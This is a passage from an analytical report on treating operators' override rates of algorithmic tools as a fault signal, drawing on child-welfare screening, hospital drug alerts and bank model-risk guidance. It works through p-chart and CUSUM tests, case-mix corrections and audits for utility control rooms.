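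Later research also suggests that people override for reasons other than error. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran an earlier analysis with updated county data and confirmed that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, workers investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If they had strictly followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated 66% and 51%. The gap was smaller because workers gave weight to things the score left out, not because they rejected the score more often for one group than for the other.

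Judging whether an override was right is also difficult. Both studies treat an offer of services as a sign that an investigation was justified, but agencies change how readily they offer services. The county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that after the county adopted a new version of the tool, the chance of services fell by 8 percentage points for one large class of investigated calls, even though the average risk score in that class had risen. Policy also changed at that time, which may explain part of the fall. A utility would have the same problem if it judged its tree-ranking program by the number of trees that foresters chose to cut, because a tighter budget would reduce cutting and make the program look worse.

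The best recent evidence comes from a randomized trial of a similar tool in another county. In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills studied 4,681 reports. For a random share of the families, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall investigation rate stayed the same.

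The teams investigated no more high-scoring children than before, so following the score does not explain the result. Their notes suggest that the score shifted their attention to facts it didn't contain, such as a recent change in the family. The researchers estimate that following the score strictly would have produced worse results, but this estimate relies on modeling because no group of families had its cases decided by the score alone. The trial also shows that an override does not always mean the output was wrong, since a family can be at high risk and still not benefit from another visit. Similarly, a forester may agree that a tree is dangerous but send the crew elsewhere because the line beside it will be out of service all month.

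### Hospital alerts that doctors usually override

Hospital software checks prescriptions as doctors enter them and interrupts with a warning if, for example, two drugs interact badly or the patient has an allergy. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Where experts compared a sample of overrides with patients' records and clinical guidelines, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

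An override rate near 90% can accompany almost any quality of judgment, as some of the individual studies in the review show.

| Alert and setting | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, intensive care, June–November 2016 | About 87% | 0% |
| Drug interactions, intensive care, July 2016–April 2017 | 91.9% | 82% |
| Drugs and kidney function, intensive care, July 2016–April 2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |
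| Doses for kidney patients, outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug allergies, inpatients, 2009–2011 | 83% | 96.5% |

If the samples in the top two rows were representative, at least 75% of the alerts in the second study were not worth following (82% of 91.9%). In the first study, at most 13% were not worth following, because experts found none of the overrides justified and so only accepted alerts could have been wrong. The two override rates differ by five points, while the error rates differ by more than sixty. Part of this gap may come from the experts, since each research team wrote its own criteria, and the first study's result of exactly 0% suggests unusually strict ones. But the override rates alone would have suggested that the two systems performed about equally well.

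Doctors who override often may still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other third put patients at risk of problems such as a dangerous fall in blood pressure. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that measured harm found that inappropriate overrides increased it.

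### Written reasons as a fault detector

A doctor who overrides an alert can often type a comment explaining why. After a student in Boston noticed that some of these comments were furious, *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) checked whether such comments could reveal faulty alert rules at Partners HealthCare, a large hospital group. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules triggered at least one alert, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and compared the complaints with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

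The researchers classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had fired when it shouldn't have, according to the rule's description. Another 13 worked as described but didn't account for something important in the patient's record. Together these 75 made up 27% of the rules in use, which the researchers call a minimum because they didn't examine rules with few comments.

One rule told doctors to prescribe a beta blocker, a common heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because the software listed carvedilol in a separate class that the rule didn't check. A comment reading "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" identified the problem more precisely than a statistic could. Another rule warned doctors about low potassium results or missing potassium tests, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for instance to report a spoiled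 sample. After the hospital group corrected this rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

The potassium rule also helps explain why a very high override rate carries so little information. More than half of the alerts were faulty. If doctors had overridden all of those and 90% of the valid ones, the override rate would have been about 95%, compared with 90% without the fault. A rate that starts at 95% has even less room to rise, and if doctors dismiss alerts by habit, it won't rise at all.

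A change in the rate can be much more informative, particularly for a rule that people normally accept. If doctors who used to follow 80% of a rule's alerts override most of them one week, someone should find out why, though the software may still be working properly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one emergency-department alert depended on the number of patients and how ill they were. Storms could similarly affect override rates for a utility's restoration plans.

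Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that the faulty ones would come first:

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 | 72% |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier picks out | 17 | 74% |

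A random order would have put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20, so counting comments did worse than chance. The study did not test the override rate, but the result is a warning against counting reactions without reading them. The good results for angry words are somewhat inflated. The researchers had used the comments to decide which alerts to investigate, so a method that picks out complaints was bound to agree with them to some extent. The hospital group decided it didn't need the classifier, because comments averaged 25 characters and staff could read them all. The team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

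Comments can reveal a rule that has been broken since its first day, because the rule still annoys people. A method that detects changes would miss it, because its alert count and override rate are steady. The same would be true of a FLISR program that a utility installed with a wrong map.

The method works only if people write something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, covered about 4.2 million overrides. Staff chose no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were gibberish such as "CCCC", so only about one override in a thousand came with a meaningful comment.

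Staff say more about some alerts than others. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a warning about blood pressure in kidney patients that fired 1,243 times and drew 98 comments. Some disagreed with the recommendation, and others complained that the alert disrupted their work or said that another doctor was responsible. Doctors overrode 59.6% of these alerts and chose "remind me next visit" for another 14.6%, so the override rate is 74% if deferrals count. To get useful comments, a control room should probably ask for them rarely and show operators that someone acts on them, because a compulsory text box on every plan would invite more comments like the Saudi ones.

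### The case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look safe and help agencies and vendors escape responsibility. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the system goes live.

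The hotline workers are a counterexample to the broadest version of this argument, because they made up for many of the scores that were too low. But their case also supports Green's demand for evidence, because the county had no way of knowing how well they would handle bad scores until researchers recalculated the scores. A utility that adds an approval step and assumes operators will catch errors also doesn't know how well they will do it, and the conditions for reviewers in the April version of SB 1011 would not have required it to find out.

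Newer research still finds automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The report also cites older aviation findings that people missed problems an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. Although the systems were not AI, these findings deserve some weight because a cockpit is more like a control room than a child-welfare hotline is.

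Many experiments may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used people recruited from an online job site for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts their normal kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This is encouraging for control rooms, where a wrong switching plan could injure a colleague. However, short experiments would not show whether operators become less watchful over months of good plans.

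The direction of an error also seems to matter. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Maryland judges who were given sentence recommendations with calculation mistakes. For violent offenses, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. If gas controllers similarly accepted pressure settings that were too high and rejected those that were too low, their override rate could look healthy even though they were accepting the more dangerous errors.

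There is mixed evidence for one reply to Green, that better design can make reviewers more effective. Fogliato and colleagues report that asking people for their own decision before they see the recommendation has helped in some studies and not in others. Explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies that it is hard to give meaningful help to people judging answers from an AI system they know is usually, but not always, right. Utilities are likely to face this situation as their tools improve.

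Training and more time are the other common proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For a control room, that could mean practicing on the program's known mistakes as well as its successes. Time pressure seems to increase overreliance, so longer reviews should help, but the controllers and analysts at Marshall had 17 hours and still explained the alarms away. They lacked an observation from outside the pipeline's own instruments.

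### What a control-room operator has

Overrides are most likely to track errors when reviewers have independent information, quick feedback, enough time and the authority to overrule the system. The Allegheny workers had independent information and probably enough time. Their feedback was slow and one-sided, since nobody visits a family that the county decides not to investigate. They had only partial authority over flagged calls, but they still overrode a third of the flags.

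A control-room operator has independent information for some decisions. Crews report by radio what they find in the field, and customers phone when their lights stay off. That is how the operator in the first example knew that part of feeder B was about to go out of service. For other decisions, FLISR and the operator may depend on the same SCADA readings and map. A utility could improve this condition more cheaply than the others by putting crew schedules, recent field photographs and raw sensor readings on the operator's screen.

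Operators get much better feedback on switching than child welfare workers get on their decisions. If an operator closes a switch and the lights come on, she knows within minutes that the plan worked. She learns much less about plans she rejects, because nobody finds out whether they would have worked. Engineers learn very little from overriding slower systems, because an engineer who cancels a transformer replacement may have changed jobs by the time the transformer fails.

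Time to check the system's output is the condition most likely to get worse. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* describes more frequent grid overloads, narrower safety margins and more information for operators to absorb. Svensson's thesis, based on interviews and questionnaires, reports that operators' work has shifted from monitoring towards action. An operator who can compare a restoration plan with the network diagram line by line on a calm afternoon may have seconds for each plan in a windstorm with thirty faults open.

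Operators generally have the authority to reject a switching plan, and probably more freedom to do so than a hotline worker with a flagged call. They also seem willing to use that authority, at least at first. Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac (2023), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, describe control-room staff as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. A high override rate in a program's first months may therefore reflect distrust of new tools, and the rate could fall as people get used to the program even if it makes just as many errors. Operators can also have less authority in practice than they do formally, as did the controller at Marshall whose colleagues told him to keep pumping.

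Overrides of switching plans in ordinary weather are therefore the most likely to reveal a fault, provided the operator has information the program lacks. Overrides during a major storm are a weaker signal, and overrides of asset-health scores are weaker still unless engineers inspect a sample of the equipment.

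## How to test whether an override rate has left its baseline

An override rate varies from week to week even when nothing has changed, so a utility needs a test that separates a lasting change from chance. If the rate has changed, the utility then has to find out whether the software, the cases or the reviewers changed. US bank supervisors have written guidance on how to interpret model overrides, and quality control has standard tests for a change in a rate.

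### What bank supervisors made of a high rate

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved results, this was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text in 2017.

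The guidance did not define a "high" override rate, and it concerned the level of the rate rather than changes in it. A model that staff had always overridden 30% of the time would have needed attention even if it had never drifted. The point about better results is more useful, but a bank can apply it only once it knows how its decisions turned out.

Older guidance on credit scoring treated frequent overrides as a problem with the staff more than with the model. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) warned that excessive overrides negate the use of a scoring model, and FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) compared a high volume of overrides to having no minimum score at all. Either the staff or the model can be at fault, and the override rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Both documents accepted a temporary rise in overrides while staff gained confidence in a new system, and a control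 room should expect one too.

The supervisors' current model-risk guidance no longer contains this wording on overrides. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not use the word "override". It includes a general expectation that banks will consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose performance deviates meaningfully from what they expected. It also mentions user feedback and records of "exceptions".

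The new guidance is not enforceable, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so similar guidance for utilities would leave out reclosers and perhaps FLISR. A utility can still borrow the 2011 approach to overrides, but should not present that approach as what bank supervisors now expect.

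### Overrides that approve and overrides that refuse

Lenders separate overrides by direction. A model scores each applicant, and the bank sets a cut-off score. FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who failed the system's criteria, and a high-side override as declining one who passed. The OCC's 1997 bulletin defines the high-side rate as the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declines, and the low-side rate as the share of applicants below it whom the bank approves.

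In an invented example, 700 applicants score above the cut-off and 300 below. Staff decline 35 of the 700 (5%) and approve 30 of the 300 (10%), for a combined override rate of 6.5%. The next year they decline nobody above the cut-off and approve 65 people below it. The combined rate is still 6.5%, but the override rate below the cut-off has more than doubled to 21.7%, and the bank is taking much more risk.

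The bank can then compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the model predicted that six of the 30 low-scoring borrowers would default and only two do, the staff may have had information that wasn't in the model. But even if the model's prediction was right, chance alone would produce two or fewer defaults about 4% of the time. The comparison also takes time, and the OCC noted that borrowers' creditworthiness may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent. The bank has no outcomes for the 35 people it turned down. Model developers can estimate how declined applicants would have performed, but the FDIC points out that this relies on assumptions.

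Utilities also can't always observe whether an override was right. If a forester cancels a recommended tree-cutting job, the utility can see whether the tree falls. If she adds a tree that the program had not selected, the utility can't find out whether it would have fallen, although the crew can check the trunk for rot. If an operator rejects a switching plan, an engineer could later run the plan in a simulator with that day's network data.

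Some banks sent applicants who scored near the cut-off (190 to 210 points in the OCC's example) to an analyst and left these cases out of the override count. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the top of that range as the cut-off for override analysis. A utility could hide overrides in a similar way by labeling its program's least certain outputs "advisory" and not counting what staff did with them.

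### Limits for a weekly rate

In another invented example, an electric utility's program recommends which repair crew to send to each fault. During staging, dispatchers overrode 400 of 8,000 recommendations, so the baseline is 5%. In live use, the program makes 200 recommendations a week, and dispatchers would override about ten at the baseline rate.

A p chart plots each week's rate between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the baseline. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula, in which p is the baseline and n is the number of outputs in the week:

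limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a baseline override rate of p = 0.05 and n = 200 decisions a week, the standard deviation is √(0.0475 ÷ 200) = 0.0154, or 1.54 percentage points. The limits are three standard deviations (4.6 points) either side of the baseline, at about 0.4% and 9.6%. The utility therefore investigates after any week with 20 or more overrides, or with none.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations keeps false alarms rare. About 99.7% of sample proportions fall within three standard deviations of the true rate, according to eCampusOntario's open textbook. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives a rate of about one false alarm in 370 points for a standard chart with these limits. An exact calculation for the crew program gives nearly the same rate, which amounts to one false alarm in about seven years.

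The utility should keep the limits based on the staging baseline. Chart software can also calculate limits from the data on the chart, but if the rate had already drifted, the drifted data would affect the limits.

The baseline is an estimate from 8,000 recommendations, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5%. At 5.5%, the chart would raise a false alarm about every two and a half years instead of every seven.

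The formula also assumes that overrides are independent, which is often untrue in a control room. One wrong map record may produce four bad recommendations in an afternoon. If all 200 recommendations in a week came in groups of four that dispatchers accepted or overrode together, the long-run rate would still be 5%, but about one week in ten would have 20 or more overrides. The utility can check for this by measuring how much the weekly rate varied during the 40 weeks of staging, when there were 200 recommendations a week. If it varied more than the formula predicts, the utility should widen the limits or count all overrides with the same cause as a single event.

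Small samples also make the chart less reliable. With only 20 recommendations a week, the upper limit is 19.6%, so four overrides raise a flag. That happens by chance about once in 63 weeks, rather than once in 370. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can't detect a fall. The OCC advised banks to base their reporting cycle on how long it takes to collect a large enough sample, and some small banks needed six to 12 months. A utility with few outputs should combine several weeks into one point.

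### Adding up small excesses

Sixteen overrides in one week could be chance, but 16 a week for a month is less likely to be. The p chart tests each week separately, so it doesn't account for the repetition. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test accounts for it by adding up the weekly deviations from the baseline.

The utility first chooses a change that it wants to detect, in this case a rise from 5% to 8%. An override is 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. An acceptance is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.92 ÷ 0.95 = 0.968. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into scores that the utility can add. Each override adds 0.470 and each acceptance subtracts 0.032. At the end of the week the utility updates the total:

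new total = old total + 0.470 × overrides − 0.032 × acceptances, or zero if the result is negative

Resetting a negative total to zero prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later rise. A normal week with ten overrides lowers the total by about 1.40, while a week with 16 raises it by about 1.62. If the total starts at zero, three such weeks in a row bring it to 1.62, 3.23 and then 4.85. With a threshold of 4.5, the utility investigates after the third week, although no single week crossed the p chart's limits.

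The CUSUM total rises in any week with 13 or more overrides, which is about halfway between the ten expected at 5% and the 16 expected at 8%. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives this halfway point as the general rule. A CUSUM test tuned this way detects the chosen change faster, on average, than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate, but it is not the fastest for other changes. The p chart would flag a single week with 21 overrides immediately, while the CUSUM test might take another week because those overrides add only about 4.13 to its total. A utility can reasonably run both.

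### Choosing the threshold

The threshold of 4.5 is only an example. A lower threshold detects drift sooner but produces more false alarms, so the utility should choose one based on how many false alarms it can investigate. The table gives approximate averages for the crew program, with the CUSUM total updated weekly.

| Test | Wait for a false alarm if the rate stays at 5% | Wait for a flag if the rate rises to 8% |
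|---|---|---|
| Weekly limits | 370 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 95 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.5 | 470 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

If each program has one false alarm in 470 weeks, a utility with 20 such programs would have one about every 23 weeks. With the lower threshold, it would have one about every five weeks. The higher rate might be acceptable if checking a flag takes a day and someone could be hurt if a warning comes late. For a program that only orders spare parts, getting the warning a week later matters much less.

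Some charts have extra rules that flag patterns such as a long run of points on one side of the baseline. According to NCSS's *P Charts*, a software manual, these rules can help find smaller changes, but using several of them makes false alarms much more frequent. A utility that adds a rule after each missed problem may end up with so many false alarms that its engineers ignore the chart.

Falling rates need a separate test, because dispatchers who stop checking also stop overriding. The lower limit of 0.4% rarely detects a fall, since only a week with no overrides is below it. If the rate fell to 2%, such a week would take more than a year to occur, on average. A separate CUSUM total, designed to detect a fall from 5% to 3%, would signal much sooner. Each override subtracts 0.511 from the total and each acceptance adds 0.021. At a rate of 2%, or four overrides a week, the total rises by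 about 2.04 a week and passes 4.5 in the third week.

### A false signal from storms

Suppose dispatchers override 2% of the program's recommendations for routine faults and 20% of those for storm damage, where roads close and crews get stuck. The staging average of 5% would then mean about one case in six came from a storm. In a calm month with 10% storm cases, the overall rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%. In a stormy month with 40% storm cases, it is 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%.

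The overall override rate has more than doubled, but the rate within each group has not changed. The stormy month would produce about 18 overrides a week, enough to pass the CUSUM threshold in the second week. An engineer who looked only at the total would start searching for a software fault.

The simplest correction is to calculate the expected number of overrides from each week's mix of cases. If the baseline override rates are 2% for routine cases and 20% for storm cases, a utility with 120 routine and 80 storm cases should expect 2.4 + 16 = 18.4 overrides, so a week with 18 is unremarkable. The same correction can reveal a change that barely affects the overall rate. If storm cases fall from 10% to 5% of all cases while the routine override rate rises from 2% to 3%, the overall rate moves only from 3.8% to 3.85%, even though dispatchers are overriding routine recommendations 50% more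 often.

Separate charts for each group are easier to understand but slower to raise a flag. In a week with 20 storm cases, dispatchers would have to override ten before the storm chart raised one. The utility also has to define a storm by something that staff can't adjust afterwards, such as wind speed or the number of open faults. If dispatchers choose the label, they may classify a case as a storm case because the recommendation was bad.

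Correcting for case mix can hide a real increase in bad advice. If the program performs worse in storms and storms become permanently more common, it will give bad advice more often than it did in staging, even if its performance in each kind of weather is unchanged. The software has not deteriorated, but it may no longer be good enough for the work it does.

### A missed signal

The opposite failure, in which the override rate stays at its baseline while the error rate rises, is more dangerous. It can happen when the catch rate falls enough to cancel out the rise in errors. The table starts from an error rate of 4% and shows three ways the crew program might change.

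| What has changed | Error rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| The software is worse | 7.7% | 80% | 2% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Dispatchers are warier | 4% | 80% | 5% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| The software is worse and dispatchers check less | 8% | 40% | 2% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

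In the bottom row, dispatchers go from accepting fewer than two wrong recommendations a week to nearly ten. No choice of limits or threshold would help the test detect this increase, because the override rate has hardly changed.

The two middle rows are hard to tell apart by override rate, because both give a rate of 8% and would raise a flag after about the same time. The utility should repair the software in one case, and in the other it should find out why dispatchers now reject good advice. The dispatchers may, for example, have just heard about an accident at a neighboring utility.

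### Checking what the override rate leaves out

Reason codes are the quickest check. The OCC and the FDIC divided overrides into those based on information the model lacked, those required by a special policy and those based on intuition. A dispatcher could choose from a similar list, with reasons such as a crew that is no longer available, a wrong location, a company rule or her own judgment. With ten overrides a week, this takes only a few minutes. But the codes are useful only if people choose them accurately, and staff at the two Saudi hospitals recorded nothing useful for most of their overrides. Reason codes also don't cover wrong recommendations that nobody overrode.

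A blind second review of a sample, like the second audit in the gas map example, finds those. The sample should include some overridden recommendations, because a reviewer who knew that every case had been accepted would no longer be blind.

Suppose the second reviewer checks 50 accepted recommendations a week, or 200 in four weeks. If she recognizes every error, she should find about two at baseline and about ten in the missed-signal case. Investigating whenever she finds six or more errors in four weeks would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time and would detect the problem in the first four weeks about 94% of the time. If she spots only 80% of the errors, the chance of detection falls to about 82%.

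At ten minutes a case, this audit takes about eight hours a week, which is a lot for a small control room. The utility could save time by auditing fewer routine cases and more cases where a mistake would be dangerous, then weighting the results. Some cases also need a phone call to the crew, in case the map is wrong.

The utility can also measure the catch rate by planting errors in simulator exercises, as in the gas-pressure example. Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, but not reliably from one of 70%. The errors should be rare, because dispatchers who expect them often will check more carefully than they do at work. If each exercise has 50 recommendations, five of them with planted errors, the utility needs ten exercises to reach fifty errors, and other staff have to cover the dispatchers' shifts.

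Later outcomes are the best evidence, but they can take hours to arrive for a crew recommendation and years for a predicted transformer failure. The OCC grouped override tracking with reports on how loans eventually performed, because the accounts needed time to age. Its early-warning reports measured changes in who applied for loans.

A utility can copy those early-warning reports by checking the program's inputs. For crew recommendations, it could track the age of crew location data, the share of faults with a missing map record and the mix of cases. In Allegheny County, where database queries wrongly returned zeros, a count of zeros would probably have exposed the fault even if no one had overridden a score.

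Banks sometimes summarize a change in their mix of applicants with a population stability index. The usual version multiplies each group's change in share by the natural logarithm of its new share divided by its old share, then adds up the results. The index is zero if the shares don't change. If storm cases rise from 10% to 40% of the total and other cases fall from 90% to 60%, it is 0.30 × ln 4 + (−0.30) × ln (0.60 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.54. The index doesn't require data on overrides or outcomes, so it works in the first week.

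Input checks take little effort to run once someone has written them, but they produce warnings about changes that don't matter. The OCC considered most credit models reasonably tolerant of changes in the market. A new type of crew truck might alter the data without making any recommendation worse. A change in the inputs is therefore a reason to audit more outputs rather than to switch the program off.

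### From a flag to a decision

In the three weeks with 16 overrides each, dispatchers made 48 overrides, 18 more than expected. Before looking for a fault in the software, an engineer should check whether the utility changed how it logs overrides, which outputs dispatchers review, or which version of the program it runs. The OCC recommended that banks keep a log of events that might affect a model, such as a change in lending strategy, and noted that many banks had no such log.

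She then calculates the expected number of overrides from the mix of cases. If the weeks were stormy enough to explain the extra overrides, she records that and leaves the program alone. She still audits a few storm cases, since a storm and a fault can occur at the same time.

If the mix doesn't explain the rise, the engineer can read the 48 overrides one by one. Suppose 20 of them involve the same depot, whose crew locations on the dispatch screen are several hours old. She can then audit the accepted recommendations for that depot, because the same stale data may have caused errors that nobody noticed. If she finds no common cause, and an audit of accepted recommendations shows no more errors than before, the most likely explanation is that dispatchers have become more cautious.

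The utility may have to restrict the program before the diagnosis is complete. It could turn off recommendations for the one depot, require a second person to approve them, or switch an automatic system to manual mode. How soon it should act depends on how much harm a wrong output could cause. Sending the wrong crew usually wastes an hour, so the utility can reasonably investigate for a few days first. If a program sets gas pressure, the utility should restrict it on the day of the flag and investigate afterwards. Restrictions also slow dispatch, which lengthens outages and gives dispatchers more work, so they may check each recommendation less carefully.

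The right repair depends on what has gone wrong:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Bad input data | Correct the data and recheck outputs that relied on it |
| The program still ranks cases correctly, but the risk at each score has changed | Recalibrate the scores or move the cut-off |
| The program no longer ranks cases correctly | Limit its use, then retrain or replace it |
| Dispatchers reject good recommendations | Show them the audit results and find out what worries them |
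| Dispatchers accept bad recommendations | Reduce their workload, retrain them or add a second review |
| A small change that will soon pass | Keep the program and continue the audit |

The OCC used the example of a credit score of 200 to show the difference between recalibrating a model and replacing it. When a bank built its model, 60 borrowers with that score repaid for each one who didn't. Later, only 30 did. If the ratio has halved at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and the bank can raise its cut-off. But if high scorers are now hardly safer than low scorers, moving the cut-off won't help, and the bank needs a new model. The OCC estimated that a new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, so a utility that has to replace its model needs a way to work without the old one in the meantime.

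Engineers should run a repaired program alongside the old version for a while and compare both against what happened. The 2011 bank guidance recommended this kind of parallel test and warned that a revised model that does no better than the original probably needs more work. The new version of the crew program could make its recommendations in the background while dispatchers continued to see the old version's.

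The last step is to set a new baseline, which the utility should do only once it knows why the rate changed and has checked the error rate. After a repair, ten weeks of data covering 2,000 recommendations would give a baseline accurate to about one percentage point either way. The utility should also audit accepted recommendations during those weeks, because otherwise it might set the baseline from a period when dispatchers missed most of the errors.

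A utility should not reset the baseline every January, because doing so can hide a slow rise. If the override rate rose by one percentage point a year, it would go from 5% to 8% in three years, and each year's chart might show nothing unusual. When the utility does change the baseline, it should keep the original on the chart beside the new one and record who approved the change and on what evidence.
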